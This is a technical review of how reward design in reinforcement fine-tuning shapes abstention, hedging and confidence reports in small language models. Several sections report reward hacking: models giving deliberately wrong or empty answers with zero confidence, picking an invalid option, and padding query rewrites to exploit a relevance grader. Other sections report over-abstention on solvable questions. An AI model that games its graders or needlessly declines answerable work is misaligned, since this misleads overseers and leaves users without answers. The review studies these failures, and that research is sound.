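Most of the reasons the models gave for declining concerned effort. Of the 44 non-answers that the researchers examined, 59% mentioned time or length ("This is taking too long"), 23% said the puzzle was too hard, and 14% came after the model reached a contradiction. In one case, the λ = 10 model followed the same reasoning as a correct λ = 0 solution but declined to answer one step before the end. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it told the model to say "I don't know" if it couldn't reach a clear answer within 4,000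 tokens.

### The same penalties in mathematics and medicine

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and with Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Both models had a short warm-up to learn the output format.

| λ | Answering threshold | Mathematics: non-answers | Wrong | Conditional accuracy | Medicine: non-answers | Wrong | Conditional accuracy |
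|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 46.2% | 21.9% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% | 78.9% | 5.2% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 0.9% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 99.6% | – | – |

The same penalty produces very different mixes of outputs because the mathematics model could solve most of its problems, while the medical model could correctly answer only about half of its questions. At λ = 2, the mathematics model declined 8% of questions and the medical model declined 79%.

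In mathematics, raising the penalty for a wrong answer (λ) from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers by 5.2 percentage points and correct ones by only 0.9. Going from λ = 5 to λ = 10 removed another 2.5 points of wrong answers but 19 points of correct ones. Most users would be worse off with that change, but it still raises the reward at λ = 10, where a 2.5-point drop in wrong answers offsets a 25-point drop in correct ones.

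The medical models also stayed selective on MedQA, whose questions describe patients at length (a median of 114 words, against 11 in MedMCQA). The λ = 2 model answered 26% of these questions and got 72.8% of its answers right.

Jha and colleagues trained two models on MedMCQA with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for a non-answer. The conditional accuracies below are calculated from their results.

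| Reward for a non-answer | Answering threshold | Granite 2B: non-answers | Conditional accuracy | Qwen3 4B: non-answers | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 6.6% | 48.0% | 7.3% | 70.6% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.7% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 50.0% | 6.5% | 64.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 71.4% | 16% | 67.4% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | – | 41% | 82.3% |

Over the same range of rewards for declining, Granite went from declining 7% of questions to declining all of them, while Qwen went from 6.5% to only 41%. Granite was right about half the time before training, so these rewards moved the threshold for answering above its average success rate. Qwen's average success rate stayed above the threshold throughout the range.

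The test had only about 100 questions. Granite's 71.4% is based on about 21 answers, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 52% to 91%. Qwen trained with a reward of 0 answered fewer questions than untrained Qwen, and was slightly less accurate on those it answered. The difference in accuracy is well within sampling error, but the run gives no evidence that training helped Qwen choose which questions to answer.

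### Factual questions and model size

On CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages to consult, Wei and colleagues compared their three-level reward with their two-level one, which scores a non-answer as an error. Each cell shows the non-answer rate and then the conditional accuracy, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Before training | Two-level reward | Three-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
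| Llama 3.1 8B, with web pages | 7.7%, 52.9% | 0.2%, 60.4% | 24.0%, 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with web pages | 12.6%, 56.1% | 1.0%, 54.2% | 32.3%, 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 15.4%, 47.4% | 0.0%, 42.8% | 45.0%, 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | 21.3%, 38.9% | 0.2%, 35.4% | 66.4%, 74.1% |

The two-level reward produced more correct answers in every row, since a model that always guesses is sometimes right. With web pages, the three-level reward lowered Llama's correct answers from 60.3% to 56.6% of all questions, but it also lowered wrong answers from 39.5% to 19.4%.

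The three-level reward also worked on models with 3 billion parameters. When given web pages, Llama 3.2 3B declined 29.6% of questions, up from 7.9%, and its conditional accuracy rose from 51.0% to 69.5%. It also got slightly more questions right overall. Qwen2.5 3B reached a similar conditional accuracy, 70.2%, but it declined 45.7% of questions, and its overall accuracy fell from 45.1% to 38.1%.

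The gain in truthfulness score (correct minus wrong) showed no steady trend with size across these five models, although Wei and colleagues suggest that smaller models gain more. The largest, Qwen2.5 32B, gained the least, at 10.9 points, but it made fewer errors to begin with and so had less to gain. The four smaller models gained between 22 and 32 points, and the 8-billion-parameter model improved the most.

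The grader mattered as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced their usual language-model judge with a rule-based check, Llama declined 96.4% of questions and got none right. A plausible reason is that the rules rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. Before training, Llama would have gained barely any points on average by answering every question, so a grader that rejected one correct answer in 18 would have turned that gain into a loss.

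### Paying for an explanation of what is missing

The rewards described so far treat a non-answer the same way for every question. In *Abstain-R1*, the reward depends on whether the question is labelled answerable. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable one, "I don't know" earns 0.3, plus another 0.7 if a second model judges that the response also correctly explains what is missing. Any output can earn another point for correct formatting.

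This reward never pays for declining an answerable question, even if the model has almost no chance of getting it right. What matters is the probability u that the question is unanswerable. Suppose the model would get the question right half the time if it were answerable, and could always explain the flaw if there were one. Leaving formatting aside, declining then earns more when

u − (1 − u) > 0.5(1 − u)

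or u > 0.6. Without the one-point charge for wrongly declining, the threshold would be only one third.

The experiments show the effect of that charge. After a supervised warm-up and GRPO on a mixture with about 30% unanswerable questions, the 3-billion-parameter model behaved as follows on the main test:

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Accuracy on answerable questions |
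|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Before training, with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Trained, no charge for wrongly declining | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Trained, charge of 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

The starting model declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, and training reversed this. However, putting five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, produced most of the same change. Compared with that prompt, training added 9 points to the refusal rate on unanswerable questions and 7 points to accuracy, and slightly reduced over-abstention. The improvement was smaller on Abstain-QA, a test that the training data didn't cover. There, the refusal rate rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on unanswerable questions and from 15.3% to 16.8% on answerable ones.

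The extra reward for explanations contributed less than the warm-up. The finished model declined and correctly explained the problem on 55.1% of unanswerable questions. The rate was 50.2% without the extra reward and 8.5% without the warm-up.

### Better choices or just fewer answers

If a model declined questions at random, its conditional accuracy would stay the same. A rise therefore suggests that the model declines the questions it is more likely to get wrong, although training may also have made it more capable.

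To separate these explanations, Mohamadi and colleagues gave the λ = 0 model the problems that each cautious model declined at least half the time. The λ = 0 model got 33.6% of its attempts right on the 154 problems that the λ = 1 mathematics model declined, against 88.5% on the whole set. It scored 75.2% on the 878 problems that the λ = 10 model declined. By subtraction, it scored about 95.5% on the remaining 1,660, almost exactly the λ = 10 model's accuracy when it answered. So nearly all of the improvement came from choosing which problems to answer.

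The λ = 1 model often declined logic puzzles that it could solve with more attempts. Asking it again whenever it declined, up to 64 attempts in total, cut non-answers from 19.5% to 0.5% and raised correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. About 79% of the newly answered puzzles were correct, well above the 50% threshold. The model may still have had good reason to decline the first time, if that line of reasoning had failed, but its "I don't know" was a poor guide to whether it could solve the puzzle on another attempt.

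Wei and colleagues found that two models can decline about equally often but differ greatly in which questions they decline. R-Tuning is a supervised method that teaches a model to say "I don't know" to training questions it had answered wrongly. Qwen2.5 7B, answering CRAG questions from memory, declined 63.6% after R-Tuning and 66.4% after training with the three-level reward. Its conditional accuracy was 74.1% with the three-level reward but only 39.8% after R-Tuning, hardly better than the 38.9% before any training. On school mathematics, which neither method had trained on, Llama declined 91.3% of the problems after R-Tuning and 2.7% after training with the three-level reward.

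Wei and colleagues also looked at difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly. Llama declined 84.5% of these after training with the three-level reward. The rate is high partly because of how they picked the questions, since leaving out a model's correct answers raises its non-answer rate. But Llama declined only about 55% of all the questions it failed to answer correctly, so it declined the difficult ones more often than this selection alone would explain.

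Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this selectivity. In one series of runs, Jha and colleagues first trained Granite to say "I don't know" to a random 30% of medical questions. After reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 for non-answers, the model answered only 27% of the test questions, and its conditional accuracy was 48.1%, the same as before any training. It declined more often but got no better at choosing which questions to decline, though this result rests on only about 27 answers.

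*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a benchmark published in October, tests finished models on an unfamiliar kind of missing information. It contains 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game *Minecraft*. Each model received five passages from the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025. The unanswerable questions, such as how many armor points copper horse armor gives, concern features whose pages editors created later. A response counted as correctly declining only if the model said that it lacked the information, not if it claimed that the item doesn't exist.

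The benchmark includes three models fine-tuned to abstain. All three declined more unanswerable questions than their starting models but attempted fewer of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning moved the models along the existing trade-off without improving it. The clearest example is Trust-Align 3B, which correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its starting model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Its decline rates on the two kinds of question differed by 33 points. The starting model's gap can't have exceeded 35.7 points, so the fine-tuning did little or nothing to help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model without this fine-tuning, declined almost as many unanswerable questions (87.7%) and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones.

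Trust-Align, however, learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses, not through reinforcement fine-tuning. Only the third model, Abstain-R1, had the kind of training this report covers. Its evaluation used a different prompt template from its starting model's, so training may not explain the whole change. Its reinforcement stage used flawed mathematics problems, which have little in common with questions about new features in a game. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that this skill transfers poorly, but it provides little evidence about selectivity on questions like those in training.

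These comparisons don't fully settle whether training makes a model better at recognising its likely errors, because the starting model may already have had that ability without using it. To test this, researchers would have to rank the starting model's answers by some measure of confidence, discard the least confident ones until both models answered the same share of questions, and compare their accuracy on the answers that remained.

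### When declining almost everything is a failure

Giving non-answers nearly 100% of the time can be the best policy if the penalty is high and the model is rarely sure of anything. One way to check is to score other versions of the model with the same penalty. If any of them does clearly better, training missed a policy the model could have learned. The scores below are calculated from the published rates, except those for the puzzles, which Mohamadi and colleagues report. The third column gives the average score of a version that answers nearly everything.

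| Run | λ | Answering nearly everything | Non-answers after training | Score of the trained model | Best score of another version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | −2.36 | about 100% | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Medicine, Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | −4.49 | 99.6% | about 0 | −0.03 |
| Medicine, Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | −0.50 | 78.9% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-4B | 10 | −0.26 | 34.4% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
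| Mathematics, Granite 2B after R-Tuning | 1 | −0.08 | 96.1% | 0.00 | 0.32 |

The puzzle run at λ = 20 clearly failed. The model trained at λ = 10 would average 0.56 points even under the λ = 20 penalty, because it answered most easy puzzles and was almost always right. The medical run at λ = 10 ended with nearly the same non-answer rate as the λ = 20 puzzle run but missed out on very few points. No other medical model scored above zero at that penalty. A small gain was still possible in principle. The λ = 0 model was right about 94% of the time on the 225 questions that the λ = 5 model usually answered, and answering only those would have averaged 0.02 points per question.

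Granite's mathematics run also failed to reach a much better policy. Jha and colleagues trained the model with R-Tuning and then with reinforcement learning that gave non-answers a reward of 0. After training, it answered 4% of the problems. Another Granite run, with no supervised stage and a reward of −0.25 for non-answers, answered every problem and got 66% right, which would have earned an average of 0.32 points per problem under the first run's reward. The supervised stage probably made answers too rare for the model to improve at mathematics, but Jha and colleagues didn't test this.

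In all five rows, answering everything loses points, which is one of the conditions under which Che and colleagues predict collapse. Two of the models still kept answering selectively and scored better than any other version. Unlike the models in Che and colleagues' experiments, they could reason before deciding whether to answer, and attempting a solution may give a model much better evidence about whether it will succeed. This explanation is a guess, but researchers could test it by training the same model on the same problems and varying only whether it decides before or after reasoning.

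## Where hedged answers come from

Graders that check only whether an answer is right score "Weghorst, I think" the same as "Weghorst". Most studies of abstention use such graders, so they don't count hedged answers separately. Training can still produce hedging when researchers deliberately reward well-judged doubt or when a flawed grader happens to give hedged text a high score.

### Four ways to hedge

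| Hedge | Example | Reward that encourages it | How a grader may treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure | "Weghorst, 60% sure" | A score that compares the figure with the outcome | Checks the name, then scores the figure by a formula |
| Verbal caveat | "Probably Weghorst" | A judge that charges less for doubtful errors | Usually ignores the caveat |
| Several candidates | "Weghorst or Van Dijk" | A search for the right name anywhere in the reply | Exact matching rejects it |
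| Less detail | "A forward" | A score for the share of claims that are true | Rejects it if the reference is a name, accepts it if each claim only has to be true |

How well a hedge scores therefore depends on the grader. Suppose a model gives Weghorst a 34% chance of being the right answer and two other players 33% each. If the grader searches the whole reply for the right name, listing all three players always earns the point, while naming one earns it about a third of the time. If the grader requires an exact match, listing all three earns nothing.

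### Rewarding an accurate confidence figure

Confidence figures are the easiest hedge to reward on purpose, because a formula can score them. The usual choice is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let c be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is

1 − (Y − c)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average score is

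p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p. A model therefore scores best by stating its true chance of being right. For p = 0.6:

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
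| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

Squaring the error allows an intermediate value of c to score best. If the score were 1 minus the absolute difference between Y and c, its average would be a straight line in c, so the best c would always be 0 or 1. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then score highest on average by claiming certainty.

### Training models to state their confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the usual reward for correct answers:

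reward = Y − (Y − c)²

A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with full confidence loses 1. At zero confidence, both earn nothing.

Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, was trained with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and with no KL penalty. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where answering takes facts from two paragraphs. Each question was given with eight paragraphs, which included both of the necessary ones for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer and a confidence figure, in that order and in separate fields.

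Every well-formed output from this model includes a confidence figure, so it formally counts as a hedged answer even when that figure is 100%. The share of hedged outputs is therefore uninformative, and the researchers analyzed the confidence figures instead. Their main measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

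They also trained two other models on the same data. Each arrow in the table goes from the result with the correctness reward alone to the result with the combined reward. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, shows the squared error a model would have if it gave its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Mean squared error, (Y − c)² | Same figure every time |
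|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.21 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 61.7% → 61.3% | 0.38 → 0.09 | 0.38 → 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7% → 61.8% | 0.36 → 0.23 | 0.36 → 0.28 | 0.24 |

When trained with the correctness reward alone, Qwen2.5-7B answered 63% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have from reporting 100% confidence on every question. The combined reward removed nearly all of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy.

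Most of the improvement came from lowering stated confidence overall. Always giving 62% would have cut the squared error from 0.37 to 0.24, and the trained Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.21. Qwen2.5-7B also varied its confidence between answers. When one correct and one wrong answer were picked at random, it was more confident in the correct one 69% of the time, compared with 50% (chance) after training with the correctness reward alone. OLMo-2 only matched the error of the constant 62%, and Qwen3 did worse. In the training data, missing evidence was the clearest sign of a likely error, but the models couldn't use it in the test because every question came with both necessary paragraphs.

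In mathematics, the combined reward lowered Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy almost unchanged at 72.7%. The benefit partly carried over to six tests unrelated to HotpotQA, where the average calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the correctness reward alone and 0.21 with the combined reward. An error of 0.21 is still large for anyone who wants to act on the model's confidence figures.

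The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of doubts did. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to write such an analysis lowered its error only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Why correct answers must earn a reward too

Used alone as the reward, the Brier score has a serious flaw, because a model can earn more from a deliberately wrong answer than from its best guess. A model that has a chance p of being right and states p as its confidence earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is 0 or 1. With a 30% chance of being right, it averages 0.79. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states a confidence of 0, it earns the full 1 point.

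A separate reward of α for each correct answer can remove this incentive. The table gives the average total for a model that states its confidence accurately.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | With α = 1 | With α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

The combined reward above is the α = 1 case, minus a constant. Damani and colleagues prove that the answer most likely to be right then gets the highest expected reward. But the incentive is very weak for hard questions, where raising the chance of being right from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward. Che and colleagues show that the benefit of a small improvement disappears when the chance of being right, p, is 0, and that any α above 1 keeps the benefit positive everywhere. They therefore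 use α = 2, which gives correctness more weight than the Brier term.

Damani and colleagues saw this flaw in practice when they took a model they had already trained to answer correctly and continued training it on the Brier score alone, a reward meant to encourage hedging. The model soon produced empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. When they used the reward to update only the analysis and the confidence figure, not the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08.

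Other scoring rules can fail even when correct answers earn a point. The logarithmic score also favors accurate confidence reports, but its penalty for a confident error has no limit. If a model reports its confidence accurately, this score plus one point for correctness averages less than zero whenever p, the probability that its answer is correct, is below about 0.65. In those cases, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence is the better choice because it scores exactly zero.

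Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from five options and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic score, the model almost always gave an invalid option with zero confidence. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. The logarithmic reward didn't cause this collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%. The game's prompt explicitly offered the invalid option, which made the exploit easy to find.

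### Declining only after training

To avoid the collapse into abstention that they found with error penalties, Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence. After deployment, a separate rule withholds answers whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ), so changing the penalty λ requires a new cutoff but no retraining.

Because the model always answers, training always has answers to learn from. If c is the reported confidence and p is the probability that the answer is correct, the slope of the average Brier score with respect to c is 2(p − c), which stays large when c is far too low. Under an error penalty, the slope shrinks as answers become rare. In the simulation where the best policy answered 46.9% of questions and the penalty-trained model answered none, the confidence method answered 44.2% and earned 97% of the best possible reward.

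A further simulation supports this explanation. Che and colleagues made the Brier score constant for reports below the cutoff, which removed the slope there. The reports then settled at the cutoff, and the model earned the same or less in use.

They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way on the mixture of hard and easy factual questions that had caused the collapse. Coverage rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81 across three seeds. Coverage was measured on easy questions that the model gets right more than 90% of the time, so ideal reports would have let nearly all of those answers through. Accuracy, evidently measured on a wider set of questions, rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the squared error of the reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run of Qwen2.5-7B ended with coverage of 0.98, accuracy of 0.94 and squared error of 0.05.

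A linear probe on the models' internal activations produced the confidence reports from the question alone, and the models didn't state their confidence in words. A user therefore sees an exact answer or, when confidence is below the cutoff, nothing. The experiment supports this way of choosing when to decline, but it doesn't show a small model learning to write hedged answers.

The argument about slopes may not fully apply when a model writes its confidence as a number. The model samples that number as text, so if it almost never writes "0.3", training has few low numbers to reinforce. Damani and colleagues' models did learn to write a wide range of numbers, so this problem isn't always serious.

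### Confidence figures against trained abstention

Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on competition mathematics, using Qwen3.5-4B. They trained one model with a reward like that of Damani and colleagues and withheld its answers when its confidence was below the appropriate cutoff. They compared it with their mathematics models trained to abstain, one for each error penalty. The table shows non-answers and wrong answers as shares of all outputs; the rest were correct. The last column shows the difference in reward, in points per 100 questions.

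| λ | Cutoff | Non-answers: stated confidence | Non-answers: trained abstention | Wrong: stated confidence | Wrong: trained abstention | Lead of trained abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.3% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 6.3% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 13.2% | 8.2% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 13.3% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 54.7% | 34.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 18.6 |

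Trained abstention did better at every penalty above zero. Mohamadi and colleagues note that the two methods would make the same decisions if their answers matched and the confidence figures were exact. They suggest that a small model uses its limited capacity better by learning one decision than by learning accurate figures for every level of confidence.

Part of the gap arose simply because stated confidence was too low near some of the cutoffs. Raising the cutoff from 0.83 to 0.91 turned 41.4% of outputs into non-answers. By subtraction, 92% of those answers had been right, just above the 91% needed at a penalty of 10. Keeping the lower cutoff would have closed about a third of the 18.6-point gap. At a penalty of 2, the model withheld answers it gave 50% to 67% confidence, although about 80% of them were right. Giving those answers would have closed most of the 4.4-point gap. Choosing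 the cutoff on a separate set of questions could therefore make stated confidence more competitive, though it would not have helped at a penalty of 5.

The results don't contradict those of Che and colleagues, because the conditions were very different. On the mathematics problems, answering everything gained points at any penalty below about 7.7, so abstention training was much less likely to collapse than on the factual questions. The model could also reason before deciding. Each abstention-trained model had to handle only one penalty, whereas the stated-confidence model had to handle all five.

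Damani and colleagues made the comparison by calibration instead of reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for a non-answer and 0 for a wrong answer, then told it never to decline and measured its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 when trained with the combined reward. Learning whether a chance of success is above 50% doesn't teach a model to tell 60% from 90%. In each paper, the method trained directly for the measure in use did better.

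### Hedges that exploit a grader

Hedging can also spread without anyone intending to reward it. In the clearest reported case, *CoRe*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries on a short-video platform, using the last video the user had watched as context. The model sampled 30 rewrites per query, and training favored the best-scoring ones over the worst. A rewrite scored well if the platform's relevance model rated videos that users had clicked above videos they had ignored.

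The rewriter learned to add clauses naming several things the user might have meant. The relevance model gave slightly higher scores when the text shared words with a video. Clicked videos covered a wider range of intentions than ignored ones, so the extra words raised the clicked videos' scores more. The system also cut rewrites off at 30 tokens and scored them without a penalty for exceeding the limit. The reward kept rising, and only the growing length and the share of truncated rewrites revealed the problem.

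The researchers then added a mild penalty for length and truncation. By their formula, a rewrite that reaches the length limit loses only about 3% of its reward. In a comparison on the same week of data, the penalty lowered the average length from 27.56 to 22.89 tokens and the share of truncated rewrites from 82% to 38%. The main reward score rose slightly, from 1.334 to 1.352. These figures don't measure how many of the added hedging clauses disappeared.

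*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes safeguards against a similar exploit in image captioning. A judge compares each caption with a reference caption, checks the differences against the image and counts the errors. A model could avoid errors by writing "possibly a dog" or "a dog or a fox", so the judge counts hedging as an error when the image is clear. A second penalty reduces the reward when a caption uses more phrases such as "possibly" and "might be" than its length allows. This still permits some hedging, which is appropriate when the image is unclear.

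Neither study involves question answering, and the captioning model has 32 billion parameters. The studies show that graders can accidentally reward hedging and that designers take this risk seriously, but not how often it happens when small models answer factual questions.

Confidence training carries the same risk if a language model judges which answers are correct. Suppose the judge accepts one in ten wrong answers when they contain a hedge. A hedged answer with a 30% chance of being right then has a 37% chance of passing, so stating 37% confidence gives the best expected Brier score. For this reason, Che and colleagues limit their claims to cases where a program does the grading.

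### Safer answers with less detail

A model can also avoid errors by claiming less. In the captioning experiments, when the reward penalized all errors equally, the average caption contained 2.18 invented details and omitted 0.49 important ones. With the heaviest penalties for severe errors, it contained 1.32 invented details but omitted 0.92 important ones. When the judge instead gave each caption an overall score, training made captions much shorter, again with fewer invented details and more omissions.

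*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in long answers to factual questions. The grader splits each response into claims and checks each one against web search results. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, a response with one safe fact scores as well as a response with fifty true claims and no false ones. The researchers report that rewarding factual accuracy alone can make responses shorter and less detailed.

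In their published comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, however, training with only the factual reward raised the share of true claims from 45.0% to 69.7% and the average number of true claims from 23.5 to 30.0. The reward formula may explain this, because it gives very short answers a lower score even when they are fully correct. It divides the number of true claims by the total number of claims plus one, so if every claim is true, a response with one claim scores 0.50 and a response with fifty scores 0.98.

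The model's answers became less relevant instead. A judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 43.5% of the time. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked who Leon Wildes was. The model called him an immigration attorney, hedged by saying that details of his work were "not readily available" and padded the answer with many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's raised the preference rate to 54.4%, with 68.1% of claims true and 29.0 true claims per response.

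### Caveats that the grader ignores

Very few studies have counted verbal hedges during reinforcement fine-tuning of small question-answering models, so it is largely unknown whether words such as "probably" become more or less common.

The training rule suggests that hedging can become less common even when the grader ignores caveats. Suppose that, on one question, replies opening with "I think" are right 20% of the time and replies opening with a name are right 40% of the time. The "I think" replies receive a below-average reward overall, so training makes that opening less likely.

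A caveat after the answer is different because "Weghorst" and "Weghorst, I think" earn the same reward. Training therefore doesn't systematically favor either ending, and the frequency of the caveat can drift by chance. GRPO also doesn't directly discourage a model from hedging more on hard questions, as long as its hedged and unhedged attempts at each question are equally accurate. Counting opening and closing caveats separately at several checkpoints would test these predictions.

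## Why the proportions do not identify the decision rule

A model's decision rule is what leads it to answer one question and decline another. Very different rules can produce the same proportions of exact answers, hedges and non-answers, so counting these outputs doesn't identify the rule.

### Five rules that decline half the questions

Suppose a model is given 1,000 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on each of the 500 easy ones and a 20% chance on each of the 500 hard ones. It declines 500 questions and gives exact answers to the rest.

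The model might be applying a confidence threshold, declining when it estimates its chance of being right at below 50%. Or it might be responding to a cue in the question, such as the topic. If all the hard questions are about football and all the easy ones about geography, declining every football question gives the same result as the threshold. The model might also decline each question with a probability of 50%, regardless of difficulty.

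Another possible rule is to avoid long outputs, since Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle models often mentioned time or length when they declined. Suppose 400 of the hard questions and 100 of the easy ones need long reasoning, and the model declines all of them.

Finally, the non-answers could be left over from unfinished training. A model that began by declining everything may still be learning to answer everything when researchers test it. If it tends to learn to answer easy questions slightly sooner than hard ones, it might decline 200 easy questions and 300 hard ones in that test.

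The last column of the table gives the average reward per question when a correct answer earns 1, a non-answer 0 and a wrong answer −1.

| Rule | Easy questions declined | Hard questions declined | Correct | Wrong | Conditional accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.40 |
| Topic cue | 0 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.40 |
| Avoiding long outputs | 100 | 400 | 380 | 120 | 76% | 0.26 |
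| Unfinished training | 200 | 300 | 310 | 190 | 62% | 0.12 |
| Fixed 50% chance | 250 | 250 | 275 | 225 | 55% | 0.05 |

All five rules give 50% exact answers and 50% non-answers. More generally, if the model declines h hard questions and 500 − h easy ones, then

conditional accuracy = 0.20 + 0.0014h

A model that declines half of these questions could therefore be right on anything from 20% to 90% of the others.

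Measuring conditional accuracy rules out some explanations. With 500 answers, the sampling error on a rate of 55% is about four points either way, which is small enough to distinguish the fixed-chance rule from the threshold rule. Conditional accuracy also differed between Wei and colleagues' two versions of Qwen2.5 7B that declined about equally often.

Conditional accuracy can't distinguish the confidence threshold from the topic cue, because both rules decline the same questions. An intermediate value such as 76% is also ambiguous, because a confidence threshold would also produce it if the model's estimates were poor enough to put a fifth of the easy questions below the threshold and a fifth of the hard ones above it.

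Which rule a model uses matters when the questions change. Given 500 easy football questions, the model with the threshold answers them all and gets about 450 right, while the model with the topic cue declines them all.

### A tiny model that repeats characters

In April 2026 Cervelet, a project that publishes on its own website, drew conclusions about a decision rule from an output mix. Its model, Thalamus, has 45 million parameters, a third as many as the smallest language model discussed so far. Each prompt contained one character, which the model had to repeat, and there were 1,409 different characters. The reward was as follows:

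| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| The correct character and nothing else | +10 |
| One wrong character of the right type | +2 |
| One character of the wrong type | +1 |
| Empty string | −2 |
| Wrong answer of several characters | A penalty that grows with length, reaching −100 at 100 characters |

Cervelet reported three zones in the model's responses after 200 training steps. The model gave the exact answer in 14.6% of cases, which Cervelet labels high confidence, and made a short attempt in about 60 cases, labeled medium confidence. It returned an empty string in 243 cases, which Cervelet explains as the model preferring silence when it doesn't know.

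These zones leave out most of the outputs. If the 14.6% refers to all 1,409 characters, it comes to about 206 cases. Adding 60 and 243 gives 509, or 36% of the total, provided the zones don't overlap. Most of the other 900 or so outputs were probably single wrong characters of the right type, because the 243 empty outputs are already counted and Cervelet reports that characters of the wrong type and long wrong answers had both dropped to zero.

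If so, the model's most common response was a wrong guess. It gave some output for 1,166 characters and got about 18% of them exactly right, or 23% if the short attempts count as correct. A model that declined whenever it didn't know the answer would have given no output far more often.

Guessing is what this reward favors. If a single character has probability p of being correct, it earns an average of at least

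10p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 9p

A guess never earns less than 1, while an empty string always earns −2, so even a guess that is certain to be wrong beats an empty string by at least three points. If the rewards are rescaled so that a correct answer earns 1 and an empty string earns 0, a wrong character earns 0.25 or 0.33. The error penalty is then negative, and an empty string is never the best option, however low the model's confidence.

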